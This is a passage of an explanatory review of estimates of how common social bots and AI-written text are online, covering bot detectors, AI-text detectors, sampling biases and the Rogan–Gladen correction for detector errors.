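*Bots in the Twittersphere* (Wojcik, Messing and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center report, gave a much higher figure than 15%, largely because it counted links rather than accounts. The researchers collected about 1.16 million tweets from the summer of 2017 that linked to 2,315 popular websites, and ran the 140,545 accounts behind them through Botometer. Suspected bots posted 66% of the links. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active humans.

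The bot share of accounts was lower. Twitter later suspended 5,592 of the suspected bots and 1,634 of the other accounts, and Wojcik and colleagues report that suspected bots were 4.6 times as likely to be suspended. Those numbers imply that about 43% of the accounts were suspected bots. This is nearly three times Varol and colleagues' upper figure, even though both teams used versions of the same detector. The most likely reason is that posting links to popular sites is what many automated feeds do. Some are harmless, such as a bot that posts pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

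SparkToro (2022), a small company that sells audience-research software, estimated that 19.42% of active Twitter accounts were fake or spam. It published the estimate two days after Elon Musk announced that his purchase of Twitter was on hold. Working with the owner of Followerwonk, a Twitter research tool, it randomly sampled 44,058 public accounts that had tweeted in the previous 90 days and flagged 8,555 of them. It counted an account as fake or spam if no human regularly wrote its tweets, read its timeline or otherwise took part, so the count also included harmless automated feeds.

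SparkToro gives a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, but this covers only sampling error. The company developed its detector in 2018 from 35,000 fake followers bought from three vendors and 50,000 other accounts. SparkToro says the detector catches a little over 65% of spam accounts and almost never flags a real person, but it gives no false positive rate to support the second claim. Some of the detector's signals, such as a missing profile picture or very few followers, also fit people who rarely use the site.

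The 20% average that Ng and Carley found comes from the largest of these datasets, with about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million users. A program called BotHunter labelled each user as a bot or a human. The seven events included the 2020 US election, the coronavirus pandemic, and the releases of the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. Ng and Carley propose 20% as a baseline, and a higher share in a future event would suggest that bot operators had taken an interest in it. That is reasonable if BotHunter's error rates stay the same across events. However, a steady 20% could also come partly from a steady rate of false positives.

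Ng and Carley note that their figure agrees with Musk's claim of 20%, and SparkToro's figure is close to both. But the studies used different definitions and sampled different groups, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Study | Accounts or posts in the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | 14 million English-language accounts that tweeted about daily, 2015–16 | 9–15% of accounts |
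| Wojcik and colleagues | 1.16 million tweets with links to popular sites, 2017 | 66% of links |
| SparkToro | 44,058 public accounts that had tweeted within 90 days, 2022 | 19.42% of accounts |
| Ng and Carley | About 200 million users who tweeted about seven events | About 20% of users on average, 43% for the US election |

None of these samples represents everyone who used Twitter. A collection of tweets leaves out people who only read and almost certainly includes accounts that post constantly. Samples from heated events are skewed further. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 accounts are bots, and during an election 60% of the bots and 10% of the people post about the vote. A researcher who collects election posts will find 30 bots and 95 people, and will report that 24% of the accounts are bots when the true share is 5%. This is one reason Twitter's figure of under 5%, which included people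 who only read, could be compatible with an outside estimate of 20%.

Samples of followers have the opposite problem, because they include many abandoned accounts. SparkToro classed 70% of Musk's 93 million followers as unlikely to be authentic, active users. Among the 27 million who had tweeted in the previous 90 days, it flagged 23%.

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of earlier studies, found that most estimates lay between 9% and 21%, with an average of about 12.5%. If most of the samples consist of active posters, the average also mainly reflects active posters, because averaging doesn't correct for how the samples were selected.

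### The dispute over false positives

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, mostly self-identified bots, and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. They requested a score for each account every day for three months in 2019 and got usable results for 4,134 accounts.

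Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but for the German politicians the AUC was only 0.77. A simulation then applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German political parties had used, to a population with 15% bots. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed 80% of the bots. A researcher using that threshold would have reported about 5% bots instead of 15%, so a detector can flag many humans as bots and still underestimate the total.

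The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the main group of self-declared bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another, compared with only 0.6% of the American politicians. A study that collects scores on a single day may therefore be hard to repeat a week later.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged at the 0.76 threshold and found one such account, which automatically shared the politician's Facebook posts on Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted. By then the developers had released a fourth version of Botometer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that it was better overall but thought their objections about foreign languages, changing scores and the unclear definition of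 a bot still applied.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) argued that studies using Botometer to detect social bots had measured little except false positives. Gallwitz and Kreil first repeated a study which had reported that 9.9% of German parties' Twitter followers were bots in 2017. In May 2019, with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 51.8% of 521,991 followers. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly over the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once.

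Gallwitz and Kreil's second check used data from a study of tweets about vaccines, in which Botometer had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts. Of the 121 flagged accounts they could examine, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. These included paediatricians, a former director at the World Health Organization and a Wisconsin farming newspaper. The other five used some automation, but not to spread claims against vaccines.

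These checks are strong evidence that most of the flagged accounts in both studies were human, but weaker evidence that bots were absent. With no bots found among 109 accounts, the true share could still be as high as about 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level, or some 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged followers. Gallwitz and Kreil did not inspect accounts that Botometer had classified as human, though they had found that it classified 61% of the bots in Botwiki, a public directory of bots, as human. In the vaccine study, another 11 sampled accounts no longer existed, and deleted accounts may well include a higher share of bots than surviving ones. Even a careful inspector can also mistake a well-disguised bot for a person.

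Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the choice of threshold makes the whole procedure circular. To make as few mistakes as possible, a classifier should call an account with features *x* a bot only if

*p*(bot) × *p*(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*(bot)) × *p*(*x* | human)

Here *p*(bot) is the share of bots in the population, and the other two terms are the frequencies of the features among bots and among humans. Suppose a pattern of activity is three times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that pattern is probably a bot. If only 15% are bots, it probably belongs to a human, because 0.15 × 3 is 0.45, which is less than 0.85. The best threshold therefore depends on the share of bots, which is what the researchers were trying to estimate.

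Researchers have used very different thresholds. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.3, partly because the developers had recalibrated the scores, and classed 21.1% of nearly a million accounts as bots. Wojcik and colleagues used 0.43 after testing Botometer on two sets of hand-labelled accounts, where the best thresholds were 0.37 and 0.42. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) repeated its analysis at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on the five-point scale, in steps of 0.1. This shows how much the results depend on the threshold, but not which threshold is right. The circularity argument is a valid objection to raw counts, but researchers can address it by measuring the detector's error rates on accounts from the population they are studying and correcting for them.

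The dispute extends beyond Botometer to the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and test such detectors. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tried to match the best published detectors with rules of at most four yes-or-no questions. In one widely used dataset, asking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" identified bots with 98% accuracy. The dataset's human accounts had been taken from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the word indicated which project an account came from, not whether a person ran it. In another dataset, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best detector.

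Hays and colleagues then left out each of the ten datasets in turn, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. For six datasets, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on bots and humans) was between 52% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model did better mainly where the datasets overlapped or came from the same research group. The models in a related test, trained on one dataset and tested on the others, used at most four profile counts, such as followers and tweets, so a detector with a thousand features might transfer better. But accuracy also often fell when Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with Botometer's own training datasets.

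The developers accept much of this criticism. Yang and colleagues call the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar accounts a critical challenge and blame a shortage of representative labelled data, which is very expensive to collect. They recommend training on more varied data and using coordination methods to find new kinds of bots. On the tool's help page, the developers had already warned users against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. The tool's fourth version combined separate classifiers for different types of bot, such as spammers and fake followers. Hays and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because simple rules could also identify which dataset a bot of a given type came from.

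Neither side's evidence supports using a raw Botometer count as an estimate of prevalence. A study is more credible if the researchers checked a random sample of its accounts by hand, including some that the detector labeled human. Comparisons between groups within one study are safer than the totals, but only if the detector makes similar mistakes in each group. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results for American and German politicians show that its mistakes may differ between groups.

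### Bots that write with language models

Older detectors relied partly on repetitive or clumsy text, which language models have made less common. Language models have also made it harder to obtain ground truth about which accounts are automated, because fluent bots are rarely obvious.

The fox8 botnet, a group of Twitter bots under common control, was an exception because it published posts that revealed an AI was writing them. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, two of Botometer's developers, used such posts to compile Fox8-23, a dataset of real AI-driven accounts rather than text that researchers generated in a laboratory.

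Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, used Fox8-23 to test new detectors that look only at what an account writes. They trained the detectors on messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, each paired with an AI-written imitation. The best detector for single messages had an AUC of 0.97 on held-out messages of the same kind, but none did better than 0.72 on individual Fox8-23 posts. When they classified whole accounts by averaging the scores of all an account's posts, the best AUC was 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97.

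| Detector's task | AUC on the team's own data | AUC on Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one message, best result | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Judge an account by all its messages, best result | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The improvement makes sense because a single short post contains little evidence, and errors tend to average out over many posts. But 0.99 is probably too optimistic for current bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that Fox8-23 dates from before AI writing reached its present quality and contains only bots that had exposed themselves. In the team's own data, the detectors also did worse on text from the larger of the two language models.

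Because these detectors use only text, they may also flag people who regularly post text drafted by a chatbot. The study does not estimate how common AI-driven accounts are, which would require a representative sample of accounts as well as a good detector.

### What researchers can no longer repeat

After Musk took over Twitter, the company ended free access for researchers to its API, the interface through which programs request data. Yang and colleagues report that many projects stopped or were suspended as a result, including studies of spam and bots. The change affects nearly every kind of evidence in this section. Varol and colleagues needed up to 200 tweets from each of 14 million accounts, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser needed fresh data on thousands of accounts every day. The critics Gallwitz and Kreil used the same access to download the followers of seven German parties and repeat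 a published result.

Researchers' access to data was unreliable even before 2023. In 2019 Twitter stopped supplying a field that showed whether a user had turned on location sharing, which had been important for detecting bots. Facebook never gave researchers comparable data on individual accounts, so its bots rarely appear in this literature. The EU's rules on data access may help, though Yang and colleagues were unsure how much data researchers would get in practice.

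Old datasets also become less useful as accounts disappear. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* started with 96,836 accounts that had endorsed false claims about cancer, but Botometer could score only 66.9% of them. Twitter had suspended 14.2%, another 13.3% no longer existed, and the other unscored accounts were private or had no tweets left. If bots were more common among the suspended accounts, as seems likely, the remaining sample understates their share.

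Researchers now rely partly on whatever data they can still get. Trokhymovych and colleagues used an archive of Reddit posts that ends in October 2018 and exported the Telegram chats by hand. Ng and Carley's study appeared in 2025, but its tweets came through an old version of Twitter's interface. All four main estimates therefore describe Twitter before it became X, so none measures the current share of bots there.

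## Estimating the share of AI-written posts and pages

Bot detectors classify accounts, so they can miss chatbot text that a real person posts. To estimate how much online writing comes from language models, researchers have to examine the writing itself. Most score a sample of pages or posts with an AI-text detector, much as bot researchers do with accounts. A few instead infer the share from changes in vocabulary.

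### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model works through a text from left to right and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots mostly pick probable words, while people make odd choices more often. Predictability alone is a poor test, because a recipe is more predictable than a poem whoever writes it. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, therefore compares the actual words with alternatives. At each position it draws other words that the model might have put there, given everything that came before, and then calculates

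score = (*L* − *m*) / *s*

Here *L* is the logarithm of the probability of the actual text, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the same quantity for the alternatives. Suppose one comment has an *m* of −650 and an *s* of 16. If *L* is −610, the score is 2.5, which is typical of a chatbot. If *L* is −655, the score is −0.3, and the comment probably came from a person. Binoculars, another free detector, uses two language models. It divides how unlikely the text is under one model by how unlikely the other model's predictions are under that same model. Neither tool needs labelled examples, so researchers can use both on kinds of writing that have no training data.

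Developers train classifiers on examples of human and AI text so that they learn to tell the two apart. Pangram, which sells AI-text detection, has released an open classifier trained on human texts, AI-edited texts and texts that language models wrote from scratch. It gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated. A classifier can detect particular words as well as subtler patterns. In the same paper's data, "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was about 21 times as frequent.

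A classifier may fail on text from models that were not in its training data. It is also hard to tell why a classifier flagged a particular text, which matters when the text has a named author. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

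Population methods estimate the AI share of a whole collection without judging any single text. Suppose a word appears in a share *q* of human texts and a share *s* of AI texts. If a fraction *a* of a new collection is AI-written, the word will appear in a share

*p* = (1 − *a*)*q* + *a* × *s*

and therefore

*a* = (*p* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*)

If "delve" appears in 1% of human texts, 21% of AI texts and 5% of the new collection, then *a* is 4/20, or 20%.

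Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this idea to peer reviews, the reports researchers write on each other's papers. They measured *q* in reviews from before ChatGPT and *s* in reviews they had a language model write, then found the value of *a* that best fitted many words at once. Their estimates of *a* for leading machine learning conferences ranged from about 6% to 17%.

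In *Delving into LLM-assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) set a minimum for *a* without using *s*. They projected each word's earlier frequency forward and measured how far the actual frequency exceeded the projection. Because *s* cannot be more than 100%, *a* must be at least this excess, *p* − *q*. In the "delve" example the minimum is 4%, well below the true 20%, but combining many words brings it closer. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024.

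These methods do not label any individual text as AI-written, and they suit large collections of similar texts, such as abstracts. On the open web, a change in vocabulary may only reflect a different mix of topics.

### New pages and all pages

In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored 490,000 English-language web pages with Pangram's open model. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. The researchers drew 10,000 at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, and counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold.

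Many of those pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The two figures are compatible. For example, if a website has 900 old human-written pages and adds 100 new ones, 50 of them written by AI, the AI-written share is 50% of the new pages but 5% of the whole site.

The 35% figure is less reliable than the 10% figure. Pew Research Center could find a publication date on only 10% to 15% of the pages in each crawl, so the July figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages. Dated pages are also not a random sample, because news articles and blog posts are more likely to have dates than pages such as a plumber's list of services.

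In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled addresses of new pages from the Internet Archive, which records when it first saved each page, for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph from each page through Pangram's commercial detector, excluding paragraphs that had fewer than 100 words or were not in English. By mid-2025 the detector classed about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, compared with almost none before ChatGPT.

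The two 35% figures cover different sets of pages, although Pew presents them as broadly in line. Dolezal and colleagues measured the newest pages in the first half of 2025. Pew measured everything dated since late 2022 that was still online in July 2026, including pages from early 2023, when AI text was rare. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, so any error those detectors share would affect both results.

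Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had changed in the ways people fear. The sites the detector flagged were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were, and their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. In months with more AI text, the pages as a whole were more similar and more positive. The researchers found no such increase in factual errors, although three-quarters of the Americans surveyed thought they were encountering more of them. The monthly correlations are weak evidence that AI text caused these changes, because AI text rose throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that rose.

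The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure for the previous month, even though both teams used the same archive and open model.

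Much of the gap probably comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left only 58% of captured pages. If Pew's sample had a similar share of short pages and the detector flagged none of them, excluding them would raise Pew's figure from 10% to about 17%. Pew also analysed all the text on a page, probably including menus and footers, which could dilute the signs of AI in an article. Visokay and colleagues also adjusted for the detector's mistakes, including the AI text it misses, while Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages.

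AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and on 11.6% in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. If people spend more time on well-linked sites, as seems likely, AI text appears on less than 24% of the pages they view. AI text also appeared on an estimated 29.5% of .com pages, compared with about 6% of .gov and .edu pages.

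The trend also depends on whether researchers count new pages or all pages. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with AI text had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Yet they also cite work by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stayed at about half from early 2025 to early 2026. Both can be true because people wrote almost all of the earlier pages, so adding new articles, about half of them AI-written, keeps raising the overall AI share.

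### Reddit comments and the votes they receive

Web crawls miss most social media. For *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli collected 38.1 million comments posted between 2022 and 2024 in 51 large subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). They tested only comments of at least 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words), because detectors work better on longer text. That left 9.0 million comments, or 24%. They counted a comment as AI-generated only if Fast-DetectGPT gave a probability of at least 0.99.

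The share of AI text was modest even at its peaks, reaching 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience in July 2023. It never passed 1.3% in r/politics, and forums about suicide and mental health had very little. Over the whole period, about 2% of active users posted nearly all of the AI text.

The highest peak, 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, is also the least convincing. Fast-DetectGPT also flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues read some of these early comments, found repetitive text without punctuation, and attributed it to older text-generating software. A simpler explanation is that teenagers were posting repetitive jokes and spam. The detector measures how predictable a text is, and repetition makes text more predictable, so at least some of the flagged comments were probably false positives.

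La Cava and colleagues also compared the votes (upvotes minus downvotes) that AI and human comments received. They had enough comments of both kinds for 102 combinations of subreddit and month. For each combination, they compared the AI comments with 1,000 random samples of human comments, and counted a difference if most comparisons were statistically significant. They found a difference in 26 of the 102 combinations, and the AI comments scored higher in 25 of those, all except r/worldnews in June 2023.

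Ten of the cases were in r/relationship_advice, where the average effect size was 0.28. Ignoring ties, a random AI comment would score higher than a random human comment about 64% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because La Cava and colleagues calculated effect sizes only from statistically significant comparisons. Seven more cases were in r/teenagers, the earliest from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. These cases may reflect how users voted on repetitive jokes.

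The researchers matched comments by forum and month but not by topic or by the author's popularity. The AI comments were also longer, averaging 419 words in discussion forums against 253 for human ones, and voters may like detailed answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that using a chatbot wins votes. It does suggest that Reddit users seldom vote AI comments down, so the ranking system is unlikely to hide them.

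### What appears in search results and feeds

Some studies come closer to the exposure share by sampling what platforms show their users. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined images and video in TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They studied the top 30 results for each of 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump. They judged that no automatic tool could handle the blurry, mixed material on these platforms, so two people labelled each post independently, without seeing its caption or any AI label. After a trial round, the two labellers disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled those by discussion.

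About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. The Instagram share is uncertain because the paper's text gives 4.9%, while the counts in its table work out to 2.8%. Both figures are far below TikTok's. Accounts that specialise in mass-producing AI content posted over 80% of the AI items in the TikTok results.

Hand labelling gives this audit better ground truth than the detector studies have, but the choice of hashtags probably raised the result. The team picked some topics partly because AI images about them had already gone viral, such as pictures of the Pope in a designer coat. A search for an everyday topic such as #plumbing might have given a much lower figure. Researchers also can't rely on counting the platforms' own AI labels, since only about half of the AI items on TikTok in the audit had one.

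For text in social media feeds, the largest figures come from companies that sell detectors. GPTZero offers a browser extension that labels posts as its users scroll. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that the extension scanned 43 million different posts between February and October 2026. From July to October, it flagged 18% of posts on five platforms as AI and another 3% as mixed.

| Platform | Posts flagged as AI |
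|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% |
| Facebook | 25% |
| X | 13% |
| Reddit | About 5% |
| YouTube | About 5% |

The overall 18% depends on where the extension's users spend their time. Even if the AI share on each platform stayed the same, the total would be about 23% if half of their posts came from LinkedIn and half from Reddit, and about 9% if only a tenth came from LinkedIn and the rest from Reddit. An undated version of GPTZero's *AI Vision*, a live dashboard with a different mix of platforms, reports its total under the headline "Today, 14.4% of the internet is AI." *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the December result as about 20% of "overall social media", although the five platforms do not include TikTok or Instagram.

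People who install an AI detector are unlikely to be typical users, and they may follow more or fewer writers who use AI. Their feeds reflect what the ranking systems show them, which a random sample of posts would not. But Cui counted each post once, however many people saw it, so the 18% is not the share of views that went to AI-written posts, even among the extension's users.

A changing set of users could also create a false trend. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that GPTZero's LinkedIn figure rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. Some of that rise may come from new users joining or from changes to the detector.

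Pangram's extension gives a similar picture. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that the detector flagged one in four long posts in data from users who had agreed to share it. The sample contained about a million posts, and two-thirds of the flagged ones came from LinkedIn, according to *LinkedIn found in the deep end of the AI slop pool* (Pash, 2026). Both companies profit from concern about AI text, and both rely on data from their own customers. Still, they use different detectors and both rank LinkedIn first, so LinkedIn probably does have an unusually high share of AI-written posts, though the exact percentage is much less certain.

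### How the counting rules move the result

| Study | Texts tested | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT, July 2026 | Score of 0.2 or more | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, paragraph of 100 words or more, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
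| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, 500 characters or more, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, adjusted for errors | About 24% |
| La Cava and colleagues | Reddit comments of 250 tokens or more, 2022–24 | Probability of 0.99 or more | At most 8.5% in any forum and month |
| Cui | Posts that extension users saw, July–October 2026 | "AI" label, not "mixed" | 18% |

La Cava and colleagues report that lowering their detection threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the share of comments labeled as AI-written. They chose the stricter threshold to avoid wrongly accusing people, so their figures are best read as cautious estimates of AI use in long comments. They also cite another team's trained classifier, which labeled about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts as AI-written.

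How a study counts AI-assisted text matters about as much. Pew's threshold of 0.2 is near the bottom of the "edited" range for Pangram's open model, so Pew's 10% figure includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot revised. A threshold of 0.63 would exclude most of those pages.

Detectors also differ in how often they flag text written jointly by people and AI. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 such texts, in which a language model had typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Pangram's open model flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. Yet on one standard test of fully AI-generated English text, the two caught 72% and 73%. At these rates, if AI wrote 10% of a website's pages alone and another 20% with a human co-author, Pangram's model would flag 26% of the pages and Binoculars 14%, ignoring false positives. Neither total would be strictly wrong, because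 the two tools respond to different degrees of AI involvement.

The share of AI text is also harder to estimate in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 17% of pages with no English contained AI text, about half the share for English-only pages. Some of that difference is surely real, but the open model caught only 36% of AI text in a test covering eight other languages. The researchers allowed for this weakness, but their test material came from 2023 models, and they had none for the languages of more than half of their non-English pages. The studies by Pew and by Dolezal and colleagues avoided the problem by covering only English, so their results don't describe the web as a whole.

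### Why short posts are hard to judge

Most votes and replies on social media concern short texts, which detectors classify least reliably. Each word adds a little evidence, so the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of words, while the random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Under this simple model, a text of 400 words separates human from AI writing four times as well as a text of 25 words.

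Suppose that at 400 words the average human and AI scores are four standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 2% of texts of each kind. At 25 words the averages would be only one standard deviation apart, and a halfway threshold would misclassify about 31%.

Dolezal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested Binoculars on texts of different lengths. In texts of up to 10 words, it caught 62% of the AI ones but also flagged 35% of the human ones. For 11 to 50 words, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 18%. Above 50 words it made almost no mistakes, and Pangram's commercial detector also did very well at that length. The test had only 20 human and 20 AI texts in each length group. Also, AI text that researchers generate for a test is often easier to spot than AI text that someone has edited before posting.

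Researchers usually leave out short texts, so their estimates apply only to longer ones. If a quarter of a forum's comments are long enough to test, and AI wrote 8% of those, the AI share of all comments could be anywhere from 2%, if people wrote all the short ones, to 77%, if AI did. The true share is probably near the low end, because few people need a chatbot to write a comment like "same here", but a bot operator who wants hundreds of brief replies has good reason to use one.

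Cui found that GPTZero flagged 38% of posts with 1,000 to 2,000 characters, about twice the overall share. People may use chatbots mainly for long posts, the detector may miss more of the short AI-written ones, or both. Visokay and colleagues also found more AI text on long pages (30%) than on short ones (15%), but their model assumed that the detectors were equally sensitive at every length. They note that their results provide no information about social platforms.

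One way around the problem is to pool an account's posts, as Trokhymovych and colleagues did with suspected bots. Pooling works well if software writes everything an account posts, but less well if a person writes most of her comments herself and uses a chatbot for one in ten.

### When people write like chatbots

People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. La Cava and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that generative AI may be changing how people write, and they call for studies that track human and AI styles over time. If the change is large, it will affect every method in this section.

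Word-frequency methods are the most vulnerable to changes in how people write, because they assume that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. In the "delve" example, the word appeared in 1% of human texts, 21% of AI texts and 5% of the new collection, which gave an AI share of 20%. If people had picked up the word from chatbots and now used it in 2% of their own texts, the true share would be 3/19, or about 16%. If human use had risen to 5%, the true share would be zero.

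Trained classifiers use many clues, so one fashionable word should not mislead them, but a general shift in how people write could. Researchers often estimate a detector's false positive rate on pages from before ChatGPT, which they can be confident people wrote. But this does not measure how often the detector flags people who have since picked up chatbots' writing habits.

The vocabulary of AI text is changing. Bestvater and colleagues counted typical AI words, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The rate more than doubled between early 2023 and early 2024, from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 words, and was still 26 two years later. Over those two years, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes on the dated pages doubled in frequency. AI writing would therefore seem to have levelled off if measured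 only by the word list, but to have doubled if measured only by em dashes. Newer models may use the listed words less, or people may have learned to delete them.

Researchers can update their samples of AI text by asking current models to write more. Recent human text is harder to collect because researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote a given post or page. Supervised exams would provide some, but people write differently in exams than on Reddit.

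## Correcting a count for the detector's errors

Most of the percentages in the last two sections are raw counts, meaning the share of accounts, pages or posts that a detector flagged. To estimate prevalence from a raw count, researchers need a short formula, the detector's false positive rate and its sensitivity. For AI text, they can usually measure the false positive rate, but the sensitivity is much harder to determine.

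### When synthetic accounts are rare

Suppose 2% of a platform's accounts are bots, and a detector is right 95% of the time about bots and 95% of the time about people. A sample of 10,000 accounts would come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| People | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All accounts | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 6.8% of accounts, more than three times the true share of bots, and only about 28% of the flagged accounts are bots. People outnumber bots 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of people produces more flags than correctly flagging 95% of bots. If half of the accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 50% of accounts, and 95% of those flagged would be bots.

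False positives distort a count more when the thing being counted is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of what the system flags is flagged by mistake. Pinterest therefore adjusts its labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, and treats a sudden rise in the estimated share as suspect until staff have checked it.

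### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged share is made up of synthetic items that the detector catches and human items that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, that is (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the raw share of positive results "a bad estimate" of prevalence. The previous section used the same formula to estimate the AI share, with the word "delve" in place of a detector's flag.

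Pew's figures for .com pages show how it works in practice. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.35% of these pages in early 2026. In four half-year samples from 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, the same model flagged between 1.04% and 1.09%, or about 1.07% on average. If 1.07% is the false positive rate, the answer depends on the sensitivity:

| Assumed sensitivity | Calculation | AI share of .com pages |
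|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.28 / 98.93 | 8.4% |
| 80% | 8.28 / 78.93 | 10.5% |
| 60% | 8.28 / 58.93 | 14.1% |

The raw 9.35% would be correct only if sensitivity were about 90%, because the false positives and missed pages would then cancel out.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that a corrected result below 0% or above 100% means the error rates don't fit the data. For example, the model flagged 1.03% of Pew's .edu pages in early 2026, and correcting that figure with the .com false positive rate would give slightly less than zero. The .edu pages had their own, lower baseline of about 0.5%, which puts the AI share at roughly 0.5% if the model misses nothing. About half of the flagged .edu pages were probably written by humans.

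### Old text as a measure of false positives

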